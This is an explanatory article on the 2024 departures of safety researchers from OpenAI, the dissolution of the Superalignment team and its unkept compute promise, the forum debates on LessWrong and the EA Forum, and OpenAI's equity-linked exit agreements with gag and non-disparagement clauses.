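# Departures from AI labs and effective altruism organisations announced on LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2024

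## The first OpenAI exits of 2024 and how readers interpreted silence

In 2024 a series of safety researchers left OpenAI, and several effective altruism organisations changed leaders. Many of those who left posted the news on LessWrong and the EA Forum, where readers sometimes noticed a departure before anyone announced it.

LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI risk, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, post there. The EA Forum is the main public forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. On both sites, users can write short posts called quick takes, which are collected on each user's own page. Some OpenAI staff belonged to these communities before they joined the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had worked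 at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two small research groups with close ties to both forums, and he kept writing on LessWrong while at OpenAI.

The exits came after OpenAI's non-profit board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. In an interview with the podcast publisher Farnam Street, Brockman recalled the planning of a backup company, "Phoenix", at Altman's house the next morning. Nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign, and Altman returned within days. The technology news site The Information reported that he regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation led by the board cleared him.

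Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman. He and Jan Leike led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The standard way of steering models relied on people rating their answers, which stops working once people can no longer judge those answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the example of a model that writes a million lines of code that no reviewer can follow. The team had given itself four years to find a method to replace human ratings.

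### William Saunders

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI's Superalignment team on 15 February 2024 and did not mention it on the forums for more than two months. In early May, under the name William_S, he published the same quick take on LessWrong and the EA Forum. Nearly all of it described his work, and he ended with the date of his resignation but gave no reason for it. He had spent three years at OpenAI, first on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise models whose output people cannot easily check. His group got language models to write critiques pointing out other language models' mistakes. He then refined a method in which one model generates explanations of the features inside another, and went on to manage four people who built a "transformer debugger" for studying such features in context. OpenAI released that tool in March.

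A reader thanked him and asked what had prompted him to post this now. He answered "No comment." A long summary of the OpenAI exits, published on LessWrong later that month, presented this as a question about why he had quit rather than about the timing of the post, which makes his reply seem more significant than it was. On the EA Forum, a reader did ask why he had resigned, and he gave no reason there either.

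### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov

When Saunders posted, forum users could already compare his exit with others. On 11 April The Information had reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Its reporters described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Sutskever and could not establish what either man had allegedly leaked. Silicon UK, summarising the same report, said the firings followed an internal investigation. In early May, a month before Aschenbrenner told his side in public, a commenter on the EA Forum suggested that his dismissal "may have been a political firing".

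He told Patel in June that he had written an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or key algorithmic secrets. By his account, several colleagues and a couple of leaders read it, and most found it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, which made leadership very unhappy. He said human resources gave him a formal warning, and someone there told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive.

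In 2024 a lawyer took him aside for a talk that soon turned adversarial. The lawyer asked about his views on AI progress and on government involvement, whether he and the Superalignment team were loyal to the company, and what he did during the November crisis, when he declined to sign the staff letter. OpenAI then went through his digital records and fired him.

He said the leak was a brainstorming document on preparedness, safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. He said staff shared safety ideas in this way all the time. When he pressed OpenAI to name the confidential part, it pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly anything a human mind can, by 2027 or 2028. That is hard to see as a secret, since the Superalignment team had publicly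 announced a four-year horizon a couple of months before he wrote the document. OpenAI's lesser complaints were that he had not been forthcoming about who had received the document and that he had discussed AI policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank. He was definite that OpenAI had told him the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of giving him a second warning.

OpenAI disputes this. It did not reply when the newsletter Transformer asked for comment for its article on the interview, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told The New York Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised, that "this did not lead to his separation", and that it disagreed with many of his later claims. The Times story, which also ran in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets,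 raising fears that others could, too* (2024), supports some of the background to his account. A hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and took details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives told employees that April, but kept it from the public and the FBI. After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo about foreign theft.

The memo and the breach are fairly well established, but the cause of the dismissal is disputed. Aschenbrenner claims that the earlier warning turned a minor second offence into a dismissal, not that the memo was the leak. Bourgeois's one sentence on the subject did not discuss the warning or the shared document. Aschenbrenner's account seems candid in some respects, since he conceded that he had been undiplomatic and "probably annoying at times". In *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy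 into…* (Goldman, 2025), one former colleague likewise remembered him as "a bit abrasive", while another, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, praised him for taking up a stalled project to watermark ChatGPT's output. But he is one party to the dispute, and outsiders cannot settle it without the warning and the dismissal papers.

Much less is known about Izmailov's case. The Information established that he worked on reasoning and had earlier spent time on the safety team, and that OpenAI accused him of leaking something. He and Aschenbrenner both co-wrote the Superalignment team's first paper, from December 2023, on whether a weak supervisor can control a stronger model. Forum users usually mentioned the two men together and counted both as losses to safety. However, Aschenbrenner spoke to Patel only about his own dismissal, so his account of the memo and the loyalty questions doesn't apply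 to Izmailov. Whether the allegation against Izmailov was fair is an open question.

### Daniel Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo, who had joined OpenAI in 2022 and whose job included forecasting the future of AI, did not announce his departure. Around 18 April, LessWrong users noticed that he had changed the short biography on his profile to say he had quit OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time ...".

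Unlike Saunders, Kokotajlo publicly gave a reason for leaving just after he left. In June he explained that he had joined hoping OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems grew more capable, but that the company "never made this pivot". He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety", and that Altman had seemed to agree but little had changed. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, again cites lost confidence and adds that he wanted to speak more freely about the industry. He was free to speak publicly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, at the risk of losing his equity.

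### What the silence was evidence of

Under Saunders's quick take, readers tried to work out what his reticence meant. One asked him to confirm or deny that he had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and remarked that a "no comment" or no reply would itself suggest he had. Because former OpenAI employees had repeatedly gone quiet when asked about such agreements, another commenter thought it safe to infer an agreement with a gag clause, which forbids the signer to reveal that the agreement exists. This commenter presumed that OpenAI had tied the agreement to its profit participation units, the claims on future profits that it gave staff in place of stock.

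Inferring a gag clause from silence was more reasonable than it may look. Someone who had signed nothing could freely say so, and someone bound by an ordinary non-disclosure agreement could usually acknowledge it and decline to discuss its contents. Refusing to answer at all makes most sense for someone who is forbidden to admit that an agreement exists. By contrast, Kokotajlo was the one who spoke openly, and a user in the thread who had talked to him a week after he left reported that he had not signed. An early copy of the thread shows that readers made the inference before a note was added saying that a journalist, Kelsey Piper, had seen the agreement and confirmed the clause.

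Others doubted that there was much behind the silence. One commenter suggested that the lack of leaks might mean there was nothing interesting to leak, and that Saunders and the rest had left over "run-of-the-mill office politics". Someone replied that a leaver could then easily have said so and reassured a lot of people. A third view was that there was no single scandal, only many subtle problems that together were reason enough to leave. One reader took the leavers' adherence to their agreements as evidence of infighting and against very near danger, because people who expected catastrophe within a year would hardly care about profit units or a lawsuit that would take years to resolve.

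A worked example shows how far the argument for a gag clause can go. The numbers are invented. Suppose a reader starts at 50% that OpenAI's exit agreement contains such a clause. Suppose too that a leaver who gets the question stays silent 95% of the time if the clause exists and 30% of the time if it does not, since some people dislike discussing contracts in any case. After one silent leaver, Bayes' rule gives

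(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.475 / 0.625 = 76%.

Each further silent leaver multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. If their silences are independent, the probability rises to 91% with two silent leavers and about 97% with three.

The three silences were not independent. Independence here means that, once we know whether there was a clause, one person's silence makes another's no more likely. These people had left the same employer, several of them from the same small team, and they faced the same kind of exit paperwork. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post published after Piper's report, put the number of former employees whom OpenAI had kept from criticising it in the hundreds. If the paperwork had contained only a strict but ordinary confidentiality agreement, cautious people reading it, perhaps comparing notes or taking similar legal advice,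 would still have tended to go quiet together. In the extreme case, where all three speak or none does, the second and third silences add no evidence, and the probability of a clause stays at 76%. If all three would be silent 90% of the time with a clause and 15% of the time without one, the probability is 86%. The silences still support the readers' conclusion, but less strongly than they would if they were independent.

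What readers could infer from silence also depended on the person's habits. In another LessWrong discussion, after Piper's report, users wondered whether Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had just taken a post at the US government's AI Safety Institute, was under the same terms. One thought he "presumably" was, and another put the probability at about 50%. A third observed that Christiano hardly ever disparages anyone. If so, he was unlikely to disparage OpenAI with or without an agreement, and readers could learn almost nothing from his silence.

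The gag clause did little to show that OpenAI was hiding something dangerous, though some readers also drew that inference. OpenAI used these terms for leavers in general, whatever they had seen, so a company without an alarming secret was about as likely to have the clause as a company with one. Finding the clause therefore leaves the probability of such a secret roughly unchanged. If anything, it makes each person's silence less ominous, because it already explains the silence. The clause does reveal something about how OpenAI treated criticism, which is fair to hold against a company that asks for public trust. The reasons that leavers gave once they could talk were closest to the guess about many subtle problems. Kokotajlo described losing confidence over time, and in September 2024 Saunders told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions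 about AGI.

### Later careers

Saunders and Kokotajlo signed an open letter of 4 June 2024 that asked AI companies to give up agreements forbidding risk-related criticism. Saunders has continued to post quick takes, including one arguing that AI labs should have full-time, salaried independent board members who hold no equity, so that they lose nothing when a decision costs the lab money.

Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research non-profit. Its *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The group then considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. The follow-up, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), is a recommendation rather than a forecast, in which the US and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In late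 November 2026, Kokotajlo debated the researcher Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives more than even odds to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AIs more competent than any human expert, while Erdil gives it about 20%.

Aschenbrenner refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers, which by his account cost him close to a million dollars in equity. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay on how soon AGI might come. He launched a hedge fund of the same name around the same time, so quickly that some former colleagues suspected he had begun preparing it while still at OpenAI. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Goldman that some people who worried about AI risk thought he had sold out.

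Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund, Situational Awareness, managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025. In July 2026 it nearly collapsed when lenders demanded more collateral for AI bets it had made with borrowed money, and it sold much of its portfolio of public shares to Citadel, a larger investment firm. By early August it had made a new $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026). Those figures imply that it had more than quintupled in the first half of the year. He promised a more measured approach to risk, but the relaunch plans described that November in Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner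 plots Situational Awareness relaunch* included trading with borrowed money again.

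## The May resignations and the end of the Superalignment team

Ilya Sutskever announced on 14 May 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI, the day after the company released its GPT-4o model and almost exactly six months after he voted to dismiss Altman. In a warm farewell, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman and other leaders he named. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, resigned the same day in a two-word post, without thanks or explanation.

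Leike explained his resignation in a thread on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", and that this had reached a breaking point. He thought OpenAI should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and effects on society. For months his team had been "sailing against the wind", and it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its broader research (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

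Altman and Brockman replied in a joint statement on 18 May. They thanked Leike, agreed that safety work had to keep pace with each new model, and said they would accept delaying a release until the model met their safety bar. Most of the statement covered OpenAI's past safety work, such as preparing GPT-4 for release, and its expectations for more capable systems. It did not mention Leike's complaint about compute.

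The LessWrong post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* covered all this. It began as a few lines of news. The writer guessed that the co-founder John Schulman would take over the team and remarked that the reasons were unclear, "as usual when safety people leave OpenAI". The writer later added dated entries on Leike's thread, the press reports and the leaders' reply, and thought the reply had almost no content. In the comments, readers supplied names and links and corrected one another. One reported that Pavel Izmailov had joined xAI, and another pointed out that he had since replaced xAI with Anthropic on his profiles.

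The comments are less reliable on Sutskever. One user stated that he had been working remotely since November. But *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to its sources, he had no access to the team's work after Thanksgiving and no part in directing it. Users also disagreed about why he left when he did, and no evidence has settled the question. Some suggested a six-month notice period, but a sceptic replied that he would hardly have given notice while he was voting with the majority to remove Altman. Another user thought he had waited to see GPT-4o released.

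### The compute promise

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a LessWrong article of the time, welcomed this as "a real and meaningful commitment" but expressed deep scepticism about the team's research plan.

Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never kept the promise. The team's quarterly compute budget was far below 20%. Researchers could also request extra "flex" compute for projects that came up between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The sources were anonymous and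 some may have had grievances, but their accounts matched one another and Leike's public statement. Someone on the team separately told TechCrunch that OpenAI had often denied requests for a fraction of the promised compute.

OpenAI's exact promise is less clear. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the fourth.

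A commenter under the LessWrong post was puzzled that people thought the compute promise was large, since it was a share of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and the company's total was growing exponentially. The table below shows the promised amount as a share of OpenAI's total compute at each date, under two of the possible meanings of the promise. It assumes, for illustration, that total compute doubles every year.

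| Date | Total compute (July 2023 = 1) | 20% of the 2023 amount in every year | 5% of the 2023 amount in every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| July 2024 | 2 | 10% | 2.5% |
| July 2025 | 4 | 5% | 1.25% |
| July 2026 | 8 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| July 2027 | 16 | 1.25% | 0.3% |

The commenter was right that the promise would have been easy to keep in later years, but a fifth of OpenAI's existing chips was a lot to give up in the early years, when every team was short of them. Another user pointed to press hints that OpenAI had run very short of compute in 2023 and that the quota had caused serious strain inside the company. OpenAI dissolved the team during this early period.

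daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a short summary of an 18-month New Yorker investigation, later put the team's actual share at 1–2% of compute. On the doubling assumption, the promised amount in May 2024 would have been about 11% of the total on the generous meaning and just under 3% on the meagre one, so 1–2% falls short of both. Only the back-loaded version, with most of the compute in the fourth year, could excuse the shortfall, but OpenAI closed the team in its first year.

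### Counting the departures

In the comments on the same LessWrong post, one reader counted seven safety-focused people who had left since November: Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Saunders and Cullen O'Keefe. The long LessWrong summary of the exits, published a few days later, also counted seven, but it left out O'Keefe, who worked on policy and law, and included Ryan Lowe, a research manager in alignment. The summary compared this number with the size of the Superalignment team, which was about 20 people according to an interview with Leike six months earlier, and called it "rather a lot".

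Of the seven people who left, Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders were clearly members of the team, and they made up about a fifth of it. Counting all seven would give 35%, but Kokotajlo worked on governance, Izmailov was working on reasoning when OpenAI fired him, and it is unclear whether Lowe belonged to the team. Kahn reported that around 25 people were still on the team when OpenAI disbanded it, so it had probably not shrunk, though it had lost both of its leaders. A commenter gave a ratio based on a more certain total: four of the twelve people who wrote the team's first paper had left within about five months of its publication.

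None of these figures comes with a base rate. The long summary also reported that when its author asked chatbots to name the ten most important people in OpenAI's safety work, over 70% of those named had already left. A reader asked GPT-4o the same question about capabilities and got 60%. Both percentages are weak evidence, because chatbots tend to name famous early employees, who have had the most time to leave. The reader's objection still stands, since people often leave AI companies and a count of safety departures means little without a count of departures among other staff.

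The best-known estimate of the departures came in August from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Those who had left by then included Collin Burns, the lead author of the team's first paper, and Schulman, who had taken over Leike's responsibilities in May. Goldman described the loss of about 14 people (47%) as "nearly half". By October, The Obsolete Newsletter had changed this to "more than half" in an article that also ran on the EA Forum.

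Kokotajlo knew the staff well and still had friends among them, but by then he was an outsider and a public critic of the company. His estimate also depended on his own judgement of who counted as an AGI safety researcher. He described the departures as individual decisions rather than a walkout: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." He could not speak for everyone's motives, and he acknowledged that some former Superalignment staff were doing similar work on other teams. OpenAI told Goldman that it was proud of its safety record and did not dispute the estimate. The estimate is probably about right for the group he had in mind, though it does not measure how much safety work OpenAI was still doing.

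### How forum readers explained the exits

One LessWrong commenter was pleased by the resignations. They argued that Superalignment had been safety-washing, meaning work presented as safety work mainly for the sake of reputation, that the alignment staff had never had the power to change OpenAI's course, and that it was better for this to be out in the open. When someone asked how anyone could have known this beforehand, the commenter cited OpenAI's eagerness to sell products, the events of November, and Altman's reported plans to expand chip production at a cost of trillions of dollars, which contradicted OpenAI's earlier framing of its safety concerns.

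The unkept promise is the best support for this view. A company that merely wants to look careful will announce a safety programme and then decline to fund it, and OpenAI did both. There is also an older precedent in *OpenAI #16*, where thezvi quotes the New Yorker's account of how Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during negotiations with Microsoft. The first item was the "merge-and-assist" clause of OpenAI's charter, a commitment to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that was close to AGI and help it instead. Altman agreed, but Amodei then found a provision in the contract that let Microsoft block any merger. By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him and eventually made another colleague confirm that it was there. Altman says he does not remember this.

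Another LessWrong user thought that OpenAI contained competing factions and that the safety side lost power as commercial pressure grew. In this account, Sutskever, Leike and their allies sincerely wanted the team, while Altman's side wanted it too, tolerated it or saw some publicity benefit in it. The user's best argument was that if OpenAI had only wanted good publicity, it would have spent the money on marketing and lobbying instead of publishing good but obscure research on AI governance, since the typical policymaker had never heard of Superalignment. Kahn's sources support part of this account, as they said Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute.

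The first commenter largely accepted the description but concluded that if one faction can drive out the other whenever it likes, the company's values are in practice those of the stronger faction. The commenter answered the point about publicity by saying that a far-sighted company would build up a record of caution early, in case the public later demanded a ban or nationalisation. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because sincere safety work would look the same.

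The timing of the refusals is a better test. If the promise was only ever for show, the team should have been short of compute from the start. If a real faction lost a struggle, the shortage should have begun or become much worse after November 2023, when Sutskever lost his influence. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems worsened after November, while one said they had existed from the beginning. Both can be true, and a general chip shortage in 2023 would also explain the early refusals. OpenAI's allocation records would settle the question by showing whether it refused the safety team more often than other teams with similar requests. On the public evidence, the faction account seems somewhat closer to the truth, because it explains the worsening and does not require Sutskever and Leike to have spent most of a year on a publicity exercise. But anyone who relied on the safety-washing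 account would have predicted OpenAI's behaviour quite well.

Later testimony bears on Leike's complaint about safety processes. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati said under oath that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she believed this was untrue. She gave this evidence in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit company, which a jury rejected that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict did not depend on whether Altman had misled her about the safety review. Murati is unlikely to be biased in favour of the Superalignment team, since Kahn's sources said she was among those who decided to refuse it compute.

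Readers also disagreed about how much they could learn from Sutskever's farewell. Some thought outsiders could learn very little from such messages, because people who leave have reasons to be kind to former colleagues, and many who left OpenAI had signed agreements not to criticise it. Others replied that such agreements didn't require praise, so Sutskever could have left out the part about safety. One suggested that "confident" might mean a 95% chance of a good outcome and a 5% chance of a fatal one.

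Sutskever's praise for OpenAI in his farewell is some evidence that he was not alarmed, though weak, because he was a co-founder about to start a new company, Safe Superintelligence, and had much to lose from a public quarrel. Leike's two-word announcement was more informative. Several observers took its lack of courtesies as a sign of serious disagreement, which he confirmed three days later. A fair test of how informative farewells are in general would compare what people wrote on leaving with what the same people said once they were free to criticise.

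### Should safety-minded people still join OpenAI?

Leike soon joined Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Jan Leike*, which shared his announcement, asked whether effective altruists should still try to join OpenAI, as the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours was still recommending. In another thread, someone suggested sending talented people to Anthropic so that a safer company would win the race to AGI, and another user replied that OpenAI had started from much the same reasoning.

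In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, posted on 3 July, Raemon (2024) asked the charity to stop advertising any OpenAI jobs. Raemon cited the broken compute promise, the exit agreements, a former board member's account of Altman misleading the board, and the warnings of former staff. Raemon granted that some individuals might do good at OpenAI, but argued that they would need a plan for keeping their own judgement inside a company that could mislead them, and that a public job board was a poor way to find such people.

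Conor Barnes, who ran the job board, replied within two hours. He agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety. But the board recommended roles rather than organisations, and since the news of the previous months it had listed only OpenAI's information security and direct safety jobs. He argued that even a reckless company wants to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world benefits if it succeeds. He also argued that safety jobs could be worth doing even if the people in them had little power.

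Raemon then asked how 80,000 Hours would recognise a job that was about safety in name only, and put the chance that OpenAI's advertised alignment role was mostly capabilities work at 60%. Barnes did not expect the team descriptions to be outright lies, but he said he would change his mind if a team published no relevant safety research for about a year or rewrote its goals to focus less on safety. The answer was useful because outsiders could check it. But it also gave OpenAI the benefit of the doubt for a year, only weeks after the company had dissolved a team whose stated purpose was safety.

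In the comments on *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*, one user defended the listings by arguing that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for someone who cared about safety to get them. Raemon agreed that this brought the effect of one hire close to zero, but still expected it to be slightly harmful, because OpenAI was good at hiring competent people and steering them into capabilities work. The disagreement mainly depends on whether a safety-minded employee can change anything from within. The May resignations are evidence against this, since Leike had far more authority than a new recruit and still gave up. They are not conclusive, because a junior researcher can produce useful safety research without winning arguments about company policy.

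A user called Elizabeth asked who would do good work in an OpenAI safety role yet need a job board to learn that OpenAI was hiring. This was perhaps the hardest question for 80,000 Hours to answer. Jeff Kaufman, who otherwise defended listing jobs at flawed organisations, conceded that there might be nobody. He saw little value in the listings, but also little harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that readers would take any listing as an endorsement, regardless of the small print. He said he would think better of the current approach if a survey found that fewer than 10% of visitors read listings that way, but nobody in the thread produced one.

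80,000 Hours kept the OpenAI listings but changed their wording. By 5 July they carried a note that the charity did not necessarily recommend other jobs at OpenAI. On 8 August Barnes announced stronger wording, under which the job board "posted" OpenAI roles instead of "recommending" them, linked to concerns about doing harm at a frontier AI company, and mentioned concerns about OpenAI's HR practices. Raemon called it an improvement. Others were less satisfied, and one LessWrong user asked, in *What should OpenAI do that it hasn't already done*, what it would take for the charity to stop endorsing the company.

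### Miles Brundage and the AGI Readiness team

Jeffrey Wu, a member of the Superalignment team, left OpenAI in July. In September, after reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company, he told Vox that the company's original non-profit seemed to have been "disempowered". The Obsolete Newsletter included his remarks in an October EA Forum article about the departure of someone more senior.

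Miles Brundage resigned in October after six years at OpenAI, most recently as senior advisor for AGI readiness, by which he meant readiness to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. He added that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this, and that being ready now was a different question from being on track to be ready in time.

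His farewell was friendlier than Leike's and more specific than Sutskever's. He wanted independence and more freedom to publish, because OpenAI's limits had "become too much". He had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company should do. OpenAI had offered to support his new work on AI policy, and he still described the company as a place where people could have a very large impact.

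In the Obsolete Newsletter, the journalist Garrison Lovely offers two explanations for this. Brundage may have had few complaints, or he may have held back because a harsh exit would discourage other careful people from joining, which would matter if they could still influence the company. Lovely's evidence for the second explanation is indirect. Brundage stressed that staff culture was especially important because regulation left so many decisions to the company. The first explanation requires less guesswork, and Brundage did state his main complaint openly.

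In the same message, he told colleagues that OpenAI was breaking up the AGI Readiness team. Its economic researchers would move to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and the other members would move to various teams. Some of its projects would go to a new Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam.

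## The exit agreements that tied earned equity to silence

Many OpenAI employees earned more in profit participation units (PPUs), the company's substitute for stock, than in salary. They could sell the units only at tender offers, which OpenAI organised. The units vested over time, and staff assumed that vested units were theirs for good.

When employees joined OpenAI, they signed papers requiring them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their equity units, including vested ones. Few people gave this much thought, because a general release normally waives legal claims against the employer. They saw the release itself only when they quit. Besides the waiver, it contained a gag clause and a lifelong promise not to disparage OpenAI. In return for signing, they only kept equity they had already earned.

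The incorporation papers of the company that managed OpenAI's equity, which Vox obtained, gave OpenAI further power over departing employees. OpenAI had absolute discretion over who could sell at a tender offer, and it could cut the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero. The control over tender offers was probably the stronger threat. OpenAI could exclude someone from every sale, so that they couldn't turn their units into cash, and still say truthfully that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

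### Kokotajlo's refusal

Forum readers had already inferred from the silence of former staff that they were bound by a gag clause. Kokotajlo then explained on LessWrong that by refusing to sign the exit agreement he had given up equity he estimated at "about 85% of my family's net worth at least". He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, but he had taken on no new ones when he left.

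A reader asked Kokotajlo whether, for every $85 of equity his family gave up, they had $100 or $15 left. He answered $15, so the equity was worth nearly six times their remaining wealth. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts its value at nearly $2 million. Kokotajlo later said that he had kept the equity after all, but he did not know he would when he refused to sign the exit agreement.

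One commenter assumed that he must have meant unvested equity, which people ordinarily lose by quitting, because companies usually offer extra severance pay in exchange for signing an exit agreement. The commenter later corrected this, calling OpenAI's terms "unusually brutal". The expectation that OpenAI followed normal business practice may also explain why so many employees had overlooked the line in their hiring paperwork.

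Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, considered raising money to replace part of Kokotajlo's loss. Kokotajlo told readers not to worry about his family. Another user suggested paying for a legal challenge instead, since a court victory would help every former employee and donors would not be left paying for OpenAI's conduct. Habryka came to think this was a slightly better use of the money.

Users also discussed whether signing such an agreement should disqualify people from leading AI safety organisations. The user Buck objected that ordinary non-disclosure agreements were harmless. He said he had signed at least three with OpenAI, one just to give a talk at its office. He thought secret non-disparagement agreements were much worse, and that signing one should probably disqualify people from jobs where others might take their silence about a company as approval.

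### The Vox reports and OpenAI's reversal

On 17 May, the day Leike publicly criticised OpenAI, Piper (2024) described the terms of the exit agreement, which she said she had seen, in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. OpenAI responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. When she asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality." Her sources close to the company understood it to be a change.

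Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that the provision about cancelling equity should never have been in any document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May, included the documents. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president of people, had signed a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the restrictive agreement. Altman alone had signed the incorporation papers, dated 10 April 2023, in three places.

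Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman knew about the clause. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because chief executives sign long papers drafted by lawyers, and no published document shows him discussing the clause. One commentator on LessWrong argued that he could hardly have believed that former employees were all giving up the right to criticise OpenAI for nothing. This is a good argument if he knew about the non-disparagement terms, but that is also uncertain. The case against the leadership as a whole is much stronger, because the letter that Kwon and Yoon signed contained the threat in one plain sentence.

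Emails in the same report suggest that OpenAI actively used the provision. In two cases it gave departing employees seven days to sign, although the joining papers allowed 60. When one person asked for another week to get legal advice, a company representative repeated the deadline. OpenAI told another that refusing could affect their equity and that the company was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual". After one former employee turned down the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead warned that he could not sell them at future tender offers.

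OpenAI then conceded most points. It promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from existing clauses, except where they bound both sides. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported on 23 May that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees and had told them in a letter that it would not cancel any vested units.

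In the letters, OpenAI told some recipients that it was "releasing" them from the clause, but told others only that it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, a weaker promise because intentions can change. OpenAI also avoided a clear commitment on tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", but the worry was about what they had signed or said.

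### Would the agreements have held up in court?

A lawyer on the EA Forum thought the agreements were probably unenforceable, though he had not seen them and was not licensed in California. He argued that a contract requires both sides to have understood the bargain, and that nobody would expect a "general release" to include a lifelong ban on criticism. He also argued that people must receive something in return for a new promise. Current employees who accept new terms get to keep their jobs, but departing employees already owned their vested units, so letting them keep the units gave them nothing.

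He allowed for two exceptions. The joining papers might have defined "general release" unusually, or OpenAI might have offered something in return, such as a promise not to disparage the leaver either. The second possibility mattered because mutual agreements were the only ones OpenAI did not cancel.

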